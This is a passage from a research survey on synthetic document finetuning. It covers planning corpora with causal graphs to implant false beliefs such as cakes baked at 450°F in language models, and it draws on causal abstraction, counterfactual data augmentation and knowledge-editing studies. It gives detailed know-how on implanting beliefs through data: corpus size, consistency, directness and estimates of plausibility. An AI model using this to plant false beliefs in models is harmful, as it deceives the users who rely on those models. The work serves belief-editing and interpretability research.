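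The earlier shortcut of planning the articles about worn-out ovens before deciding why bakers use more heat therefore works only if every way of reaching 450°F wears ovens out equally. If expensive fuel led manufacturers to adopt a new, gentler heat source, the graph would need a direct arrow from fuel prices to oven wear. Without that arrow, the list of changes could be incomplete.

The random draw suits a corpus in which some bakeries turn up the dial and others buy new ovens, because documents about repairs should reflect that mixture. The random draw doesn't suit a world in which every bakery made the same change.

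A writer may also accept a small error. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables can be preferable to an accurate but complicated one, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops a looser relation based on τ-abstraction. In the bakery, if a degree on oven B cost $2.20 in total instead of $2, the three interventions in the table would add between $200 and $220 to the average bill. A coarse model that predicted $210 would be off by at most $10, too little for a reader of the documents to notice. With the older oven, at $4 a degree, the best single prediction would be off by up to $100.

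### Looking for the graph inside the model

Researchers also use causal abstraction to study neural networks. The network is the detailed model, with its activations as variables, and the coarse model is a hypothesis about what the network computes. This suggests a way for corpus writers to test whether a trained model has learned the graph used to plan the corpus.

The main tool is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state, then runs the network on another input, the base, and replaces the same part with the recorded values. If that part represents a variable in the hypothesised graph, the output should change as the graph predicts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition, in which the graph has a variable for whether to carry a one. The base is 27 + 64, which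 needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the swap moves only the carry, the network should answer 81 instead of 91.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the graph give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses it as a graded measure of approximate abstraction. Interchange interventions test whether the network uses the information in an activation, whereas the truth probes that Slocum and colleagues used can show only that the information is there.

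Single neurons rarely correspond to single variables, so researchers usually have to transform the activations before matching them to a graph. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Atticus Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The hypothesised graph first checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no group of neurons that corresponded to either check. After they rotated the space of activations, so that each new axis could combine many neurons, the graph fitted. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training it so that the swaps have the effects the graph predicts.

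To test the cake belief, a tester could start with a base question that asks how long the ovens will last in a shop that bakes lasagne at 350°F. The source question asks the same about a cake shop, without giving a temperature. The tester first uses questions about other foods, with stated temperatures, to find the part of the model's internal state that carries oven temperature, then copies that part from the cake question into the lasagne question. If the model really believes cakes bake at 450°F, its estimate of how long the lasagne shop's ovens will last should fall. The copying should change little if the model only recites 450°F when asked and otherwise still assumes 350°F, or if the test is run on the model before SDF.

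This would test whether the implanted value feeds into the arrow from oven temperature to oven wear, which the model probably learned in pretraining. Most target facts change the value of a variable without changing such arrows. But the inverse cube law changes an equation, so a tester would have to check whether the model computes orbits in a new way.

None of the works in this section applies such a test to an implanted fact. Their experiments use tasks such as arithmetic, grammar and comparing objects, where researchers can write down the complete, correct graph. A graph of ovens and bakeries is much less certain, and a failed test might mean only that the model represents kitchens differently from the person who drew the graph.

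### Maps that fit any network

A more serious objection is that the test may be too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all inputs distinguishable and can lead to every possible output. A flexible enough map can then identify which inputs the swap combines and make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the result hardly depends on the network's own computation.

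Their experiments show that this can happen. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. With a flexible map, randomly initialised models reached 100% interchange accuracy. A tester who used such a map could "find" the planned graph in an SDF model, and just as easily in a model that had never seen the corpus.

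One reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define what a network computes relative to a set of permitted maps, and a rotation was enough for the matching task. In the task about Juana, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, roughly in line with its ability to do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps, but they cite evidence that networks encode some information in ways a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues partly answer this worry by reporting that, as of 2025, they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

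A second safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible maps failed on the new names. For the cake belief, a tester could search for the temperature variable using one set of foods and test the resulting map on another.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that even simple maps can make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't follow. They invented a grammar rule under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model follows this rule, yet an almost purely rotational map made a language model appear to do so by linking two unrelated directions in its activations. One direction separates male from female subjects, and the other makes plural verbs more likely. Swapping along a line between them carries gender information into the choice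 of verb, which the model never does by itself. The researchers call the result a parasite feature and prove that even pure rotations can produce one, under stricter conditions.

The swaps worked for the carry in addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, which supports the same interpretation. For real agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could line up.

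An SDF model could easily contain a parasite of this kind. One direction might separate questions about cakes from questions about other food, and another might raise or lower any estimate of cost or lifespan. Together they could look like an arrow from oven temperature to oven wear. As a control modeled on the absurd grammar rule, the tester could run the same search for a graph that nobody planned, such as one in which egg prices determine how long ovens last. If that graph passes as easily as the planned one, passing is no evidence that the model adopted the plan.

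## Counterfactual data augmentation and what edited text teaches

Researchers altered training text long before SDF. In counterfactual data augmentation, they take real training examples, change one factor in each, change whatever should change with it, and add the results to the training data. The usual aim is to stop a model from relying on coincidences. This work is useful to a corpus writer because it measures what models learn from edited text, including text in which the editor missed something.

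### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

A classifier trained to separate positive film reviews from negative ones may learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review because the horror films in its sample happened to get poor reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, call an association spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path. To break such associations, they paid crowdworkers to rewrite reviews. Each editor had to reverse the verdict, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One editor changed a sports film's "worst ever" scene to one of the "wildest" and raised the film's rating from 3 stars to 8. The resulting training data paired 1,707 edited reviews with their originals.

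An edited review of a horror film is still about a horror film. When the originals and edits are combined for training, "horror" appears about equally often with each verdict, so the word no longer helps the classifier predict the verdict. The table gives results for a support vector machine, here a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
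|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier trained only on originals learned almost nothing that still worked on edited reviews, and doubling the number of originals hardly helped. BERT, a language model with extensive pretraining, lost much less accuracy, falling from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edited reviews. Training on both sets also helped BERT with other kinds of text, such as Amazon product reviews, where it scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited film reviews.

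Two people edited each review, and on average both changed only about a quarter of the words that either of them changed. The overlap was smaller for long reviews. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's verdict, much as a target fact can have many possible points of divergence.

### Engineers in Spanish

Counterfactual augmentation can also reduce gender stereotypes. If a collection of text mentions male engineers far more often than female ones, researchers can add copies of the sentences with the gender reversed. In English, this mostly means swapping words such as "he" and "she". In Spanish, articles and adjectives must also agree with the noun, so "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta".

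Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated the extra changes. Their program parses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must follow, and puts those words into the right form. To decide which words must follow, it scores every possible assignment m of grammatical tags to the words:

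```
P(m | sentence)  ∝  Π  φ(m_i) · ψ(m_i, m_j)      over all grammatically linked words i and j
```

The factor ψ is high when two linked words agree, and φ is higher when a word keeps its old tag. The program therefore changes as little as agreement allows, which resembles the historians' minimal rewrite rule. In tests on Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, training on the augmented text reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average. The stereotyping measure compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer".

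Swapping gendered words without repairing the rest of the sentence led a model trained on the text to assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "el ingeniero bueno". Similarly, a corpus writer who replaces 350 with 450 in a recipe and changes nothing else risks teaching a model bad baking advice.

Even the full program found only about three quarters of the Spanish words that needed to change, and fewer in Hebrew. It had trouble with phrases like "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), where grammar doesn't require the two nouns to match, so it could make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine. Zmigrod and colleagues explain that the program cannot detect that both nouns refer to one person. In causal terms, it intervenes on one word, but the person's gender is the common cause of both words. An editor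 who changed the person's gender first would know to change both nouns.

### Billiard balls from different games

A third form of augmentation recombines real examples. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error from recordings of a scene. Two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table don't affect each other until they come close. A program can therefore combine one ball's movement from one recording with the other ball's movement from another to create a new, physically possible scene. The program has to check that the balls are independent in both recordings and in the combined scene, where one ball might now be in the other's way.

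If a scene has m independent parts, recombining those parts across n recordings gives up to nᵐ combinations. In a version of the video game Pong, adding one recombined step for each of 25,000 real ones raised the agent's average success score from 13.2 to 43.8. Overall, the method helped about as much as doubling the real data.

Pitis and colleagues had to use causal graphs that hold only in particular circumstances. Over a whole game, any ball might hit any other, so a graph of the whole game would have to connect nearly everything. The cake graph also holds only in particular circumstances. It has no arrow from oven temperature to the price of eggs, which is reasonable for the situations the documents describe, though someone could invent a situation in which hotter ovens made eggs more expensive.

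### The same false sentence, two lessons

Augmentation usually teaches a model to ignore a factor or to isolate its effect, whereas implantation teaches the model a false value for that factor. The film reviews therefore come in pairs with opposite verdicts. But a corpus about cakes baked at 450°F has no matching documents at 350°F, because those would teach the model that bakers use either temperature.

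A more recent experiment shows how similar the text can be in the two cases. Language models asked whether one sentence follows from another tend to answer yes if their training data presented the second as true, whatever the first says. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, trained this bias out of several models with 11,000 examples. They extracted pairs of expressions such as "was assassinated in" and "died in" from news articles and filled in names at random. One example asks whether "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" implies that he died in London.

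They then tested the models on pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. Before training, Llama 3 8B answered "yes" 23 percentage points more often when it judged the second sentence true than when it didn't. Training reduced the gap to 6 points, while prompting the untrained model to reason step by step reduced it only to 14.

The example was meant to teach what an assassination implies, and Jobs's name only filled a slot. A corpus meant to implant the false belief that he was assassinated could contain exactly the same sentence, but the surrounding examples would differ. In the first kind of dataset, the names change from one example to the next and only the inference stays constant, whereas an SDF corpus repeats the same false event across thousands of documents with varied topics and formats.

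Both methods assume that the editor has changed everything that depends on the chosen factor and nothing else. If every document about baking cakes at 450°F gives a baking time of 45 minutes, the model may learn that temperature doesn't affect baking time. If the editor changes too much, the extra changes become clues. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time, although the editors were supposed to change only what the verdict required.

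In SDF, the real recipes that the model read in pretraining serve as the originals, so the model can use any regular difference between them and the synthetic documents to learn which temperature applies where. One such difference is that the synthetic documents tend to describe their facts as surprising. This also has effects outside the probes. When Slocum and colleagues asked trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact.

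### What the editors left alone

Later studies of edited text were less encouraging than the first. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Edited examples helped models on new kinds of text, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples, and they sometimes made models worse on deliberately difficult cases.

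Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation, which an invented set of film reviews can illustrate. Suppose the editors reverse each verdict by changing the adjectives but forget the star ratings:

| Review | Verdict | Adjectives | Stars | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | Favourable | Warm | 8 | Romance |
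| A, edited | Hostile | Harsh | 8 | Romance |
| B, original | Hostile | Harsh | 3 | Horror |
| B, edited | Favourable | Warm | 3 | Horror |

The adjectives match the verdict in every row. Genre no longer predicts the verdict, as the editors intended, but neither does the star rating, even though it is an excellent guide to what a reviewer thinks. A classifier trained on these four reviews can't distinguish a real signal that the editors neglected, such as the star rating, from a coincidental one, such as genre. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if the edited signals are weak enough, training on the edits gives a worse model than training without them.

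The same thing happened with real data. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original inference examples and 700 edited versions, in which editors had changed the answer only by inserting words. On new examples of the same type, it scored 79.3%, compared with 74.9% after training on unedited examples. On examples where editors had changed the answer by adding or removing a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on unedited examples. When the researchers kept the number of examples fixed but included more types of edit, the models did better on text from a different source.

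Editors' habits also created new spurious correlations. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so negation became even more strongly correlated with contradiction in the edited data. On examples where negation didn't mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

Stronger models gained less from the edits. The full set raised BERT's score on text from a different source from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He suggest that ordinary examples can already teach a better model most of what the edits reveal. This may matter for SDF, where the models are much stronger and already know that baking times depend on heat. But the comparison is loose, because these classifiers learned to predict a single label, whereas SDF trains a model to predict every word of a document. Nobody has shown that a consequence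 missing from an SDF corpus loses its connection to the target fact in the same way.

Researchers have tried several remedies. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger and looser changes to film reviews, which in some settings worked better than edits people made by hand. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes extra training constraints that push a model to use more of the relevant signals, with gains of 1.0% to 5.9%.

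The remedy closest to planning with a causal graph is to use causal assumptions to choose what to change. Feder and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, did this for text classification, using additional data about each text. Their classifiers beat the alternatives even after the researchers badly corrupted the generated examples, so the method doesn't seem to need perfect counterfactuals. They also found that augmentation without causal assumptions can make a model worse, and they list getting the causal graph right as an unsolved problem. *Federated Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports similar benefits for images, where causal guidance helps to preserve an object's own features and play down the background. Both papers support thinking about causes before editing, but an SDF corpus needs a graph that describes a whole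 region of the world, while a classifier's graph only has to separate a few relevant factors from irrelevant ones.

### Which qualities of a document matter

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of synthetic documents help implant a belief. They started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the false fact only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised the documents to improve one quality at a time. Belief strengthened substantially when the documents were made more consistent with the universe context, and also when they were made to state its content more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

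The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. The researchers edited their finished corpus to attribute its claims to famous people and institutions, to plausible invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and all three versions worked about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The small effect of source credibility contrasts with their finding that a false universe context in a conversation has more effect when the user sounds authoritative.

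The result about consistency supports careful planning, but only for consequences that the universe context already covers. The result about directness seems to be a reason not to write documents about remote consequences, such as repair bills. A writer can avoid this conflict by stating in the repair bill that the 450°F setting wore out the heating element.

The format of the text also mattered. Documents worked better than plain explanations of the false fact, even when the researchers matched the total amount of text. Conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on the user's words as well as the assistant's.

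### Diversity from a graph

Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of diversity by keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents and varying the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the false fact nearly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse on indirect questions, which test whether the belief has affected the rest of what the model says.

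We would expect this result if models learn consequences from documents about them. However, a new prompt changes a document's format as well as its subject, so the improvement might come from seeing the fact in many formats. One could test these explanations by comparing a corpus that covers many consequences in one format with a corpus that covers one consequence in many formats.

Researchers can also use a graph to generate diverse text systematically. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the entities in each text, such as people, places and concepts, and then write passages about how many different pairs and triples of them are related in that text. An article about dentistry, for example, yields a passage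 on fluoride and enamel. The final corpus contained 455 million tokens.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts alone lowered it slightly, to 38.2%. Paraphrases helped, but accuracy improved more slowly as more were added by the researchers, who stopped adding them at 38 million tokens.

Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how rewriting a text can teach a language model more than the text states. They assume that the language model memorises the relations it reads and infers nothing further. If a book connects A with B on one page and B with C on another, the language model learns those two connections but not the one between A and C. A rewritten passage about A and C has to go through B, so it states the missing connection. In this account, most of the gain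 comes from writing out inferences that the trained model doesn't make itself.

A corpus writer could do the same with a causal graph by writing documents about pairs and triples of variables. The ten-variable cake graph has 45 pairs and 120 triples. Many of these combinations aren't worth a document, but a document about recommended temperature and burnt cakes would have to explain how baking time connects them.

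An entity graph can't replace the causal graph, because its links have no direction and it contains only entities from the source text. If the universe context never mentions ovens wearing out, no pair of its entities will lead to a document about repairs. EntiGraph also had an easier task, because its source texts were obscure and little in pretraining contradicted them. Its steady improvement with more text may not carry over to a fact that contradicts much of what the model learned in pretraining.

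### How much text against how much evidence

An SDF corpus competes with everything the model has read that supports the real fact. To find out how many documents are needed, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Models usually began to believe the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, they had largely adopted the subtle falsehoods and the false events from before the knowledge cutoff, at least when answering simple questions. Belief in egregious falsehoods kept increasing with more documents.

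Less plausible facts also needed more distinct documents. With the amount of training held constant, repeating a small corpus worked about as well as using a large one for plausible facts. But for one egregious fact, replacing 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

A writer can estimate how hard a false fact will be to instill before generating a corpus. Before SDF, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 facts, this log-probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this much less well.

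In one respect, these results favour the premise that the new documents can outweigh the real evidence left in the model. Models trained on 20 million tokens about baking cakes at 450°F recommend that temperature, despite all the recipes in pretraining. Yang and colleagues say that leading open models train on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 750,000 times the size of a typical SDF corpus. Text that comes last and keeps to one subject evidently has far more influence than its share of the total.

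The results also show that models don't add up evidence as Good's formula says an ideal reasoner would. Prior odds matter to both, but unlike the models, an ideal reasoner would give a respected institution more weight than an anonymous source and would learn little from the ten-thousandth document that repeats the same claim. A writer can still use weights of evidence to find the real records that conflict most with the target fact, but not to calculate how many documents it will take to overcome those records.

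Changing a model's answer doesn't remove the evidence for the old answer, which may be why the gravity model could still reject the altered law it was trained on. A few thousand documents may be enough for a plausible fact to pass most tests that don't involve outside evidence. Beliefs in egregious facts often failed under criticism even after training on 40,000 documents, and no experiment has shown that a larger corpus would fix this.

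Prior plausibility leaves roughly 40% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be noise, since there were only 24 facts, and some may reflect how much other knowledge would have to change if a fact were true. To check, a researcher could draw a causal graph for each fact, count the consequences that its universe context leaves out, and see whether that count predicts which beliefs fail among equally plausible facts. If it does, it would be better to use documents to fill those gaps than to repeat the target fact.

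## What a model infers beyond the documents, and what it should leave alone

If a trained model inferred the consequences of a false fact, a corpus writer would need only a short list of changes. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes are baked at 450°F would infer that ovens wear out sooner, because it has already learned how heat affects them. Propagation is the spread of a trained change to related beliefs that the training text did not state. Ideally, it would follow only the arrows of the causal graph, so the model would revise its estimate of oven repair bills but not of egg prices.

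Much of the evidence comes from knowledge editing methods that change one short fact at a time. They are cruder than SDF, but researchers can try them on thousands of facts without writing a corpus for each.

### Facts within two steps of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relation. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then asks about six types of related fact:

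| Type | What it covers | After the edit to Prince |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule about the relation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Other subjects that lead to the edited one | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a new sibling |
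| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | So does Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same |

To generate these questions, the researchers had to write by hand which relations depend on which, and by what rule. They could do this because they used only 54 relations, so the resulting list of changes covers a very small world.

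They tested three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters, counting only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model had known before the edit. The average score across the six types was between 38% and 66%. Scores on aliases were high, at least 86.8%, but on GPT-2 no method reached 40% on logical generalisation, relation specificity or either type of composition.

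Logical generalisation was harder for well-known subjects. When Cohen and colleagues edited the model GPT-J with the method ROME, the edited model scored 53.8% on logical generalisation questions for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest that an edit to a popular subject has more connected facts to change. If so, propagation is weakest for facts that affect many others, where a corpus writer would most like to rely on it.

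Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of its failures. In 45% it gave no real answer, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. A corpus writer therefore can't assume that a consequence missing from the documents will keep its real-world value, because training may disturb the old belief without replacing it with the right one.

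The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The models could often work out a consequence when the prompt stated the new fact, so their poor scores after editing don't show that they were unable to reason. The edited weights apparently didn't supply the new fact at the reasoning step that depended on it.

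These models are all old and small by current standards. The questions also stay within two links of the edit, and they depend on definitions or database entries rather than on estimates such as how long ovens last.

### Similar gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a pattern in which facts change together. They used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability indicates how to adjust each weight in the model to make that answer more likely. For two facts x and y, each with a question q and an answer a, they compute the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

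```
GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇ P(a_x | q_x),  ∇ P(a_y | q_y) )
```

A value of 1 means the same adjustments favour both answers, and a value near 0 means the adjustments that favour one answer are largely unrelated to those that favour the other.

Calculus gives a reason to expect this to matter. If a small training step of size η moves the weights so as to raise log P(x), then to a first approximation

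```
change in log P(y)  ≈  η × ( ∇ log P(x) · ∇ log P(y) )
```

where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Nothing on the right depends on whether y follows from x. Two facts that use the same weights will move together even if they are unrelated or contradictory. ROME and its successor MEMIT, the methods that Qin and colleagues tested, calculate their updates differently, so the formula is only a guide to them.

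On RippleEdits, gradient similarity correlated with how well a change spread, with the correlation reaching 0.85 in some settings. The data fell into two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They also stress that they haven't shown that gradient similarity causes changes to spread.

Their examples of failure fit the formula well. One edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Given the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still tend to output "Syria", and the gradients of the statement and its negation are very similar. When asked which language he speaks, the models should now output "Arabic" but often output "Syria" again, and the gradient for "Syria" is closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" is. In Baichuan, a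 model trained in Chinese and English, an edit in one language hardly affected answers in the other, and the gradient similarity between the languages was close to zero.

For a cake corpus, this suggests two opposite errors. The model may start answering 450°F when asked the right temperature for lasagne, because the question looks much like the training documents, even though the causal graph has no arrow from cakes to lasagne. It may also fail to change its answers about a bakery's repair budget, which the graph does connect to cakes, because those questions look quite different from the documents. A researcher can use the graph to identify both kinds of question in advance. They could also compute gradient similarity between a few sample documents and each item on the list of changes, and write extra documents for the items with the lowest scores. Qin and colleagues don't test any such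 use.

### An edit compared with an exact answer

RippleEdits marks answers right or wrong, but most causal consequences are probabilistic. A different education, for example, makes a different career more likely without guaranteeing it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) critiques the whole idea of editing and also introduces a test in which the correct probabilities are known exactly.

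The researchers generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an artificial world based on Wikidata. It expresses 100,000 true facts in simple sentences of the form "subject, relation, object". Five relations influence five others. For example, where people studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. Some sentences give a wrong object, but the right one is always the most frequent. The researchers trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

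They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to serve as an ideal reasoner. It starts with a count of one for every possible object and adds one for each sentence that names that object. To get the probability of an occupation, it averages over the places where the person might have studied:

```
P(occupation | person) = Σ  P(occupation | university) × P(university | person)
                         over universities
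```

Suppose there are only two universities, A and B, and nine sentences say that a woman studied at A while none say B. The probability of B is 1/11, or about 0.09. To raise it to 0.95, the edit has to count as 189 sentences saying B, since (1 + 189)/(11 + 189) = 0.95. If 10% of A's graduates and 70% of B's are politicians, the probability that she is a politician should rise from about 0.15 to 0.67.

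Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such edits to the language model, finetuning it on the new sentence each time. The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the ideal reasoner's. The last two columns cover only edits that should also change the answer to a downstream question, such as what the person's occupation is.

| Question | All edits: before | After | Downstream answer should change: before | After |
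|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Another fact about the same subject | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same relation, another subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Another relation, another subject | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The edits always took hold and did almost no damage to facts about other subjects, but they had practically no effect downstream. The figure of 0.76 looks good only because the correct downstream answer stays the same for most edits. Where it should have changed, the model's probabilities for the downstream facts were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit. Even when asked directly whether the new sentence was true, the model was no more confident that it was than before the edit.

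The result may be a little unfair to the language model, because the formula makes a person's occupation depend only on the university. Sentences that state the occupation directly help establish what each university's graduates usually do, but the formula gives them no separate weight as evidence about that person. Someone who had read many times that a woman was a Hollywood producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. A corpus writer faces the same problem whenever pretraining data directly records a consequence. If thousands of real documents state how long ovens last, even a good reasoner might not infer a new figure from the temperature alone.

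The model was also tiny, and once a model has memorised everybody's occupation, learning how occupations depend on universities does little to improve its predictions on the training data. SDF trains much larger models on thousands of varied documents, but the same design would still suit SDF. Researchers could implant a fact about an artificial world through full documents and know exactly how far every other probability should move.

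### Giving the model a reason

These edits introduced the new fact without explanation. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why edited models so often contradict themselves. In one example, a model edited to believe that cricket began in Australia gives that answer and then explains at length that the game really began in England.

They call the frequency of such answers the self-refutation rate. A language model judge counts an answer only if the answer asserts the new fact, then explicitly denies it, and doesn't return to it at the end. The researchers ask each question directly and also in a harder form, where they give the old and new answers as options and ask the model to talk about the subject as well. A self-refuting answer to any of these prompts counts against the edit. The rate covers only edits for which the model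 gave the new answer when asked directly, so that a method can't score well by failing to change anything.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 47.3% with one editing method and 29.4% with AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues compared with SDF. To test whether the editing methods caused this, Li and colleagues took an unedited model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and forced its reply to begin with the false answer. The model refuted itself in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also included a short story about how the change had happened, the rate fell to 6.6%.

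The paper treats the 95.6% as evidence that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed, but this seems too strong. The unedited model retained the true fact, and we would want an honest model to correct a false statement that someone had attributed to it. The figure does show that a bare assertion carries little weight against everything else the model has learned, but the rates for edited models are better evidence about editing.

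A language model writes each story as a news article, using background from Wikidata. The article has to state the new fact, declare the old one obsolete and offer a plausible mechanism. Separating the effect of the explanation from the effect of repeating the claim would require a control article of the same length that asserts the fact without giving a reason.

The explanations take at least two forms. One story gives a cause for the new fact itself. A diplomatic agreement leads engineers to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and move it to Rome, which gives the imagined world a point of divergence. The cricket story gives a cause for people's belief in the new fact. Historians discover documents from the 1790s that describe the game in colonial Australia, which explains why the old records were wrong but not how cricket came to be Australian. The specification for these stories doesn't require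 effects, such as what now stands on the tower's old site in Paris, so a corpus writer would still have to work those out from the causal model.

Li and colleagues then train the model to behave as if it had read the story. Their method, called CODE, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the story and its weights stay fixed, while the student never sees the story and learns from the teacher. Training has two stages:

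1. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning for each question. The researchers keep the one that makes the new answer most probable and finetune the student on it.
2. The student writes its own answers. At every token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

The quantity that the second stage minimises is

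```
average over the student's answers y of   Σ_t  KL( teacher(· | q, story, y_<t)  ‖  student(· | q, y_<t) )
```

where q is the question, y_<t is the answer up to token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the student practises on its own answers, it gets corrections at the places where it would otherwise drift back to the old fact.

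The main test uses questions that require chaining several facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where this sport began?" The table gives results on two-step questions for training with and without the story.

| Model | Story | Single steps correct | Whole question correct | Self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 36.9% | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 85.2% | 67.0% | 6.5% |
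| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 71.0% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 89.2% | 75.3% | 5.8% |

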